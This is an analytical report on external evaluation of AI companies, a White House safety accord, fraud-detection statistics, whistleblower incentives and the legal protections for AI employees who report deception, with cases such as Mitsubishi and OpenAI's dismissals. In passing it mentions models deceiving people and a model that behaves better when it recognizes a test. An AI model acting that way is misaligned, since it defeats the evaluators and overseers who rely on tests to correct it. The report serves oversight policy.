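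Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, by Transluce staff, of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. The staff will have access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the unredacted report will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

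| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Takes no donations from AI companies or their staff | OpenAI must approve each staff member |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Released models only, and OpenAI can request redactions |
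| Who pays | METR's own funders | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but points out that Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employees' access. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

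METR's arrangement is better on access and publication, but its independence is open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

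METR's funding is less of a worry. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR's funds come from individuals, charities and government bodies, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could financially afford to lose Anthropic's cooperation. Losing access would still hurt METR, and a company may not readmit an evaluator that criticizes it too sharply.

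Transluce plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. This is a valuable safeguard against a company withholding the one fact that matters, as Pentalpha did in *Global-Tech*. Transluce can also judge whether OpenAI's tests are good at finding deception. But the materials it lists do not include customers' conversations, so it can't directly measure how much models' behavior in tests differs from their behavior in ordinary use.

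### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the US government something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
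2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This resembles the three lines of defense that Schuett recommends, with an outside auditor added. The auditor would matter most at a company like Volkswagen, because an executive who wants to launch can't filter what the auditor tells independent directors.

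The companies agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves." The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

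Each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Auditors who work for a famous company under close public attention may stay honest to protect their reputations, but Gujarat's auditors also had reputations to protect. The government could improve the accord cheaply by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a fund that all six companies pay into, and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

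The US government already does some testing of its own. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the White House has kept its framework for evaluating models private, as Nolan (2026) reported in August. Secrecy can make it harder to cheat on a test. Volkswagen, for example, exploited a driving profile that anyone could look up. But officials had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. This makes a defeat device harder to catch, because the companies being evaluated know more about the framework than the public does.

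## How often insiders expose corporate fraud

Auditors and outside evaluators have to discover what some of a company's employees already know. A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing to managers, the authorities or the public, can make that search unnecessary. Employees expose more large frauds than auditors do, but most frauds probably never come to light.

### Who exposed large American frauds

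Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. After further screening, they had 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who started its exposure. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

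In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists 13%, auditors 10.5% and the SEC about 7%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some journalists and short sellers may have received secret tips from employees.

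Ten of the 27 employees hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. It is not always clear that the company was retaliating, since several were also suing for wrongful dismissal, and an employee may report a fraud in revenge for losing a job.

### How much fraud stays hidden

All these percentages describe frauds that somebody discovered. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. From late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for the next scandal. If these clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, then

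chance of detection in normal times ≤ (share of other companies with an exposed fraud) / (share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud)

For example, if fraud was exposed at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, the normal chance of detection would be at most one in three. It could be lower, because some frauds may have gone undetected even under the extra scrutiny.

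The estimates ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for accounting cases brought by the SEC. The two measures that suit the method best gave the best estimate, 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" again means alleged fraud, since companies nearly always settle these suits before anyone proves intent.

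The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with, because the extra exposures would then partly reflect extra fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found no difference in quality between Andersen's audits and those of other auditors.

The two studies together give a rough answer to how often insiders expose corporate fraud. Employees started the exposure in 27 of 216 known cases, or 12.5%. If only a third of frauds become known, employees expose about

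0.125 × 0.33 ≈ 4%

of all large frauds. Using the 2023 paper's 47% detection rate for securities fraud in general, which is closer to the kind of lawsuit in the first study, gives 6%. Neither figure includes frauds that a company quietly stopped after an internal complaint, and the studies don't define fraud in quite the same way. Still, an executive planning to deceive investors would apparently face only about a one-in-twenty chance that an employee would be the one to expose it.

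### Tips and internal hotlines

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports a much higher figure. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly 24% of the cases.

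But these cases were mostly frauds against the employer. About 90% involved staff stealing or misusing the company's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. An employee who reports a deceptive product is accusing the company rather than helping it catch a thief, and is often also accusing the managers who would receive the report. The 17% that Dyck and colleagues found is therefore a better guide to deception by an AI company.

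Internal reporting can also prevent a scandal. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports submitted to more than 1,000 listed American companies through one vendor's system. More than half concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

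According to their summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements when use of the system was one standard deviation higher. So a board should be wary of treating few hotline reports as good news. The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, though. Well-run companies may both encourage complaints and give people less reason to sue, and companies with weaker governance did use their systems less.

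### The insider's decision

Suppose an engineer knows that a system card contains a false refusal rate. Whether to report it depends on a comparison, which we can write as

p × (V + R) > q × C + L

Here p is the chance that someone with the power to act will listen, V is how much the engineer values stopping the deception, and R is any reward for a successful report. On the other side, q is the chance of retaliation, C is the harm it would do to the engineer, and L is the pain of turning on colleagues. People don't make this choice by explicit calculation, but the formula helps show which changes would matter.

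Suppose the engineer would give up $100,000 to see the deception stopped, retaliation would cost $200,000, and disloyalty would feel as bad as losing $20,000. The chance of being heard is 30% and the chance of retaliation is 80%.

| Change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $180,000 | No |
| Chance of being heard rises to 60% | $60,000 | $180,000 | No |
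| Chance of retaliation falls to 40% | $30,000 | $100,000 | No |
| $600,000 reward | $210,000 | $180,000 | Yes |
| $300,000 reward, and a 60% chance of being heard | $240,000 | $180,000 | Yes |

An engineer collects a whistleblower reward only if somebody acts on the report, so doubling the chance of that would let a reward half the size provide the same incentive. Employees have reason to doubt that anyone will act. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many don't know that regulators' whistleblower programs exist, or are unsure whether regulators would investigate.

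The comparison leaves out Sussek's point that an employee may be unable, as well as unwilling, to bear the losses from reporting. An engineer with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to get through a year without pay, even if a reward would eventually more than cover it. The comparison also leaves out the option of resigning and saying nothing, which protects the engineer's reputation and does them far less harm than reporting.

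### What retaliation and rewards do to reporting

Losing a job hurts less where unemployment benefits are generous. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. This suggests that fear had kept some employees from complaining, and that at least some of the complaints were well founded.

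Most evidence on rewards comes from the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The technician who reported eClinicalWorks received about $30 million this way. In the 2009 study, employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was.

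Healthcare workers may still differ from other people in ways that are hard to measure. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing courts. It covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three appeals court decisions made suing more rewarding in only some parts of the country. Courts in those areas received 6.9% more suits.

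They also traced what happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. Employees said the company had fired them in more than a third of cases, and they reported no retaliation in only 21%. Yet the longer-term damage looked milder than the 2009 study had suggested. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% of the next jobs were at least as good as the old ones. Whistleblowers earned up to 8.6%, or about $6,500, less a year than similar colleagues, while their expected reward was about $140,000.

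The income figure deserves some caution because the researchers inferred it from the median income of each person's neighborhood, so they would miss a pay cut that didn't make someone move. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos also report in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that the losses fell mostly on rank-and-file employees and hardly at all on middle and senior managers.

### Mitsubishi Motors' ignored warnings

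Mitsubishi Motors broke Japanese rules on fuel economy testing for about 25 years, on nearly every model it sold in Japan, according to the summary by its investigation committee, which interviewed 154 people. The rules required carmakers to use a particular coasting test to measure how much resistance a car meets on the road. Laboratories need this figure to test fuel economy on rollers, and the lower it is, the better the mileage. Mitsubishi used another method, then used a computer program to work backward and produce records that looked as if it had followed the rules.

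On February 18, 2005, at an event where recent recruits presented proposals, a new employee said that Mitsubishi should use the legally required test. About 20 officials heard this, including senior members of the performance testing department, according to Autoblog's *Employee warned Mitsubishi execs about mileage cheating in 2005* (2016). They later told the committee that they did not remember it, which the committee found hard to accept.

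Nothing changed, and by that December staff had also begun lowering the resistance figures to reach fuel targets. For one version of a small car, the eK Wagon, they used only their lowest measurements. For the next version, they redrew the data to give lower figures, without justification. For a related model, they subtracted a further amount from the figures.

The second warning came from a compliance survey of all employees in Japan in early 2011. Some answers alleged false reports of test results and false entries in certification documents. Fortune's *Here's What Investigators Concluded About Mitsubishi's Cheating Scandal* (2016) reported that managers did not pass the responses up the line, but according to the company's own report to the transport ministry, a summary reached the president that November. It mentioned false reporting, though not fuel economy. A panel of outside ethics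 advisers also heard the results and urged a quick response.

The compliance department then asked each division to check any allegations made against it. The head of performance testing, whose department was doing the cheating, replied that there was "no problem" and that the allegation was a misunderstanding. Compliance staff accepted this without investigating, and nobody told the president the outcome of the checks. The company was developing a new eK Wagon at the time. The car's false fuel figures became public in 2016, after Nissan, which sold a version of it, noticed a discrepancy.

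In the insider's decision, p was close to zero, so encouraging more employees to speak up would have achieved little. Mitsubishi has since promised to have a third party check such allegations. An AI company could do the same by sending complaints about a safety test to someone who neither ran the test nor reports to whoever did.

### Weak claims and late reports

Critics worry that rewards attract people who have poor evidence and hope to get rich. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of False Claims Act suits ended in a settlement, and that whistleblowers had first reported internally in only half of cases. Both figures are consistent with many opportunistic claims.

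For policy, however, the question is whether the additional claims that a bigger reward brings in are good ones. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer. The share of suits that it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement. Employees were no less likely to complain internally first. The rise in settlements is the weakest of this evidence, because one of the court decisions improved whistleblowers' bargaining position, which could have led to more settlements even if the claims were no better. But that would not obviously lead the department to spend longer on a suit or to join it. Dyck and colleagues also found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere.

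The complaint that whistleblowers come forward too late is stronger. In the cases ACFE collected, frauds discovered through a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with six for those discovered through surveillance or monitoring. Frauds lasted 11 months at organizations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one, so some of the delay seems avoidable. Companies cause part of the delay. Whistleblowers in the False Claims Act suits said their employers had mostly ignored the problem and had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases.

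Even 11 months may be too long to wait for an insider's report about an AI model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. Even if monitoring has already revealed that a model deceives people, a late report could still be valuable as evidence, because an insider can often say who at the company knew.

### Would AI company employees speak up?

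None of these studies examined AI companies, so any prediction about them involves some guesswork.

| Feature of AI companies | Likely effect on reporting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large unvested equity | Lower | Indirect evidence on the cost of losing a job |
| Small job market | Lower | Indirect evidence from whistleblowers' careers |
| Strict confidentiality | Lower | Indirect evidence on access to information |
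| Strong safety convictions | Probably higher | Inference |
| Doubt about whether the conduct is illegal | Lower | Inference, with some support from Mitsubishi |

Employees receive unvested shares only if they stay long enough. Suppose an engineer has $2 million of them and, as in the False Claims Act suits, a one-in-three chance of being fired for reporting. The expected loss is about $670,000, nearly five times the expected reward in those suits. The study of unemployment benefits suggests that losses like this discourage reporting, though it concerned much smaller sums. The 2009 study tried counting employees with valuable stock options among those with a financial reason to expose fraud, and this did not help explain who came forward. But it counted options as valuable if they averaged as little as $6,699 per employee. Shares that have already vested could make reporting easier, since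 an engineer who has sold enough of them can afford to be fired.

The job market matters because 35% of the whistleblowers with online profiles changed industry for their next job. A hospital billing clerk can do similar work elsewhere, but someone who specializes in training frontier models has only a handful of possible employers. A rival might welcome a whistleblower, or might worry that they would report it too.

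Confidentiality can stop people from reporting fraud by keeping them ignorant of it as well as by frightening them. In the 2009 study, having inside information raised the chance of exposing a fraud by about 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when larger frauds counted for more. If a company limits its safety results to a small team, fewer people have anything to report. The studies did not test whether confidentiality agreements themselves silence people.

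Many people join AI companies because they worry about the technology, which should give them more reason to stop a dangerous deception. But the same worry can also keep them quiet, because an engineer who believes their employer is more careful than its rivals may fear that a scandal would let a less careful company take the lead.

Uncertainty about the law probably discourages reporting, because it makes regulatory action and a reward less likely and gives the engineer a respectable reason to wait. The rule at Mitsubishi was explicit, yet the committee listed a weak awareness of breaking the law among the causes of the cheating. An engineer who finds that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test has no rule that clear to point to.

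## What protects an AI company employee who reports deception

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of the deception that employees of AI companies might discover breaks no rule written for AI. An employee's protection also depends on where they work, their job and whom they tell.

Suppose an engineer maintains the servers at a large AI company in San Francisco. The company's model passed a month of safety tests, but the engineer notices that customers are getting a later version, which the company trained for two more weeks to make it better at coding. Nobody tested the later version, and the company published the old results in its system card as if they applied to that version. The engineer has no reason to expect a catastrophe, and could tell a manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a journalist.

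### SB 53 and its anonymous channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars developers of the largest AI models from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

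When there is no risk of catastrophe, the engineer has to rely on SB 53's rules for developers. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework and, when it releases a new or substantially modified model, publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk. If the framework promises to test whether every such model can help with biological weapons, releasing an untested one violates SB 53 even if it turns out to be harmless. SB 53 protects reports of violations even when the risk isn't catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) objects that the law protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, but that is true only of reports about dangers.

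The company could reply that two weeks of extra training didn't substantially modify the model, a judgment that SB 53 leaves largely to each developer's framework. It could also deny that the engineer is a covered employee, which SB 53 defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, this definition might include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees covered, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

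Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must send anyone who reports monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A rule like this might have helped at Mitsubishi, where the president heard about the allegations but never learned that the accused department had simply denied them.

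Anonymity won't protect the engineer much if only three people know about the switch, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who wrote a report. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause for their belief to win a retaliation claim. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their job and have no claim under this section of the law.

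A covered employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues. The company may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

### California's general whistleblower statute

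The engineer probably has a safer claim under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee in the state who reasonably believes that a law has been broken. A violation of SB 53 qualifies, so the engineer can report one without being a "covered employee" under that law. A violation of California's false advertising law also qualifies, which would help if the skipped tests had measured how often the model lies to customers, since SB 53 might not cover those tests at all.

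An engineer can report deception to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If the employer punishes the engineer within 90 days of the report, courts presume retaliation unless the employer gives a legitimate reason. The engineer can sue for lost pay, but the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

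Neither California law covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses). LawAI adds that evaluation firms also get no protection from retaliation. An outside tester who reports a client to the attorney general could lose the contract and have no claim under SB 53.

### Securities rules for listed and private companies

Employees of companies listed on American exchanges have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Anthropic's staff gained it when the company went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The act also covers many contractors' employees. It protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, wire fraud, mail fraud, bank fraud or violations of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

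If the engineer worked at Anthropic, protection would depend mainly on whether the switch looked like one of these offenses. Telling customers that a model passed tests it never took, in order to sell it, could be wire fraud. Falsely telling investors that the company tests every model could be securities fraud if the claim matters to them. The engineer needs a reasonable belief, not proof, though some courts have expected the suspected fraud to be linked to shareholders.

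An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect employees who leak to the media, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled on that ground against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

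The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people whose original information leads the SEC to impose more than $1 million in penalties. They can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. A worker who suffers retaliation can also get double back pay. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an engineer who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws.

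An SEC rule bars both listed and private companies, including OpenAI, from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees or anyone else from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation.

### Europe and New York

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than any of these laws, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. That act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and document the results, so releasing an untested version could be a breach.

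An employee can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool that lets people send encrypted, anonymous reports and answer follow-up questions. If an employer punishes an employee who has reported, it has to prove that it had another reason. Courts can order interim relief and compensation, though details depend on each country's law.

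The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Normally the employee must first report to an authority and wait three months, or sometimes six, for appropriate action. Exceptions include cases where the public is in imminent danger or the employee has good reason to think the authority would not act. Without an impending catastrophe, the engineer would probably have to wait, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

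An engineer in Paris or Dublin could use these protections. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but would find it much harder to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section, so AI workers there rely on section 740 of the state's labor law. It covers employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They usually have to try in good faith to tell the employer before going to a public body. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages. A serious danger to one person can be enough under section 740, whereas SB 53 has a threshold of 50 victims.

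### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. It would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. The main clauses, in the text published by the U.S. Senate, are these:

| Clause | What it would do |
|---|---|
| People covered | Protect current and former employees and independent contractors |
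| Security vulnerabilities | Protect reports of lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI |
| AI violations | Protect reports of AI-related breaches of federal law, or of failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Recipients | Cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and colleagues with the authority to act |
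| Investigations | Protect people who start, testify in or assist an official investigation |
| Retaliation | Ban dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting and harassment, including after someone has left |
| Enforcement | Send complaints to the Labor Department, then to a federal court and jury if there is no final decision within 180 days |
| Relief | Require reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees |
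| Waivers | Void any contract that gives up these rights or requires arbitration first |

The bill would help most with dangers that are serious but legal. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose to a handful of patients, and its developer ignores the problem. That falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but it could easily be a substantial and specific danger.

The bill would help less with the switched model. A breach of SB 53 is not a breach of federal law, so the engineer would have to argue that the switch was a federal offense such as wire fraud. The bill also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers a popular chatbot, although the bill's examples suggest that the senators meant products in which AI is only one feature. The bill also offers no reward, so an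 employee with a lot of unvested equity has less reason to take the risk of reporting.

Twenty-two advocacy groups endorsed the bill, S. 1792, in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it has not received a vote. The unofficial tracker congress.wiki lists no progress since the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who present the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement. However, S. 1792 already covered contractors.

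A proposed amendment must be adopted before it becomes part of the bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If S. 1792 has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

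### Whom the engineer can safely tell

The next table assumes that the engineer works where each rule applies and reasonably believes that the switch broke a relevant law.

| Rule | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | If a covered employee | If a covered employee | No | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies | Yes, for the listed kinds of fraud | Yes, if federal | No | No |
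| Dodd-Frank | Only after also reporting to the SEC | Yes, the SEC | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | No | Under strict conditions |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | No |
| S. 1792, not yet law | Yes, for breaches of federal law | Yes, for breaches of federal law | No | No |

None of these rules protects a report to a private evaluator, even though an evaluator might understand the problem better than anyone else. The engineer could instead take the same evidence to a government evaluator, such as the Commerce Department's AI testers, because reports to a federal agency can be protected.

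The engineer can also consult a lawyer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for confidentially giving trade secrets to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't by itself stop the company from firing the engineer.

In California, the engineer's safest course is probably to write to a manager, name the law the switch seems to break, and go to the attorney general if nothing happens. Writing only "this feels wrong" might be just as honest, but it would be much harder to defend as a report of lawbreaking.

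### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticize the company, or they risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

Vox made the terms public in May 2024. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back vested shares. His signature doesn't prove that he read the provision, but it makes his claim not to have known about it less convincing. Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested shares and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it.

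In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reproduced. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other channels had failed, if those people did so without unnecessarily disclosing trade secrets.

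The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get permission before talking to federal regulators and to waive any reward. OpenAI replied that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. If the allegation is true, the agreements would have violated the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements.

SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities or inside the company. It would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to be free to warn the public. A company can still ask departing staff to promise not to criticize it in the press, as long as the agreement allows legally protected disclosures. The main thing stopping OpenAI from doing this is its own promise, which it made under pressure from journalists.

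### Company policies and their ratings

OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, which provides an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven AI developers on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

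Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticize the company, and said Anthropic was releasing people from those promises. In its safety policy that year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations and said that no agreement would stop them from publicly raising safety concerns.

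The institute graded the companies before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to have a reporting process and tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish the policy, so outsiders still can't easily compare companies. Even a published policy would show little about how managers treat people who use it. More useful evidence would be the number of reports, how long investigations took, and how many of the employees who reported were still at the company a year later. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, but this won't include reports made only within the company.

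### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

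OpenAI defended the dismissals again on October 9, saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

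The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports. They denied dealing with outsiders in any way that went beyond their jobs. Each also gave a separate explanation:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job.
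- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he believes it fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
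- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes.

The accounts of Balesni's conversation and Wang's email come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers. They consider the dismissals evidence that companies can't police themselves, and note that two days earlier OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which promised outside evaluation.

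By mid-October OpenAI had not published the evidence from its investigation, said exactly what the researchers had shared, or named the organization that received it. Nobody has shown that the information concerned an incident OpenAI was hiding, or that OpenAI acted because of the researchers' views on safety. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a real rule selectively. To find out whether OpenAI did, an investigator would need to know how it had treated other employees who opened the wrong email or shared similar details with a supplier.

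It is doubtful that the researchers OpenAI dismissed legally count as whistleblowers, although Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thought it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organizations, and withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers could base a claim on an internal report of a suspected violation if they had also made one, but the published accounts do not establish that they did.

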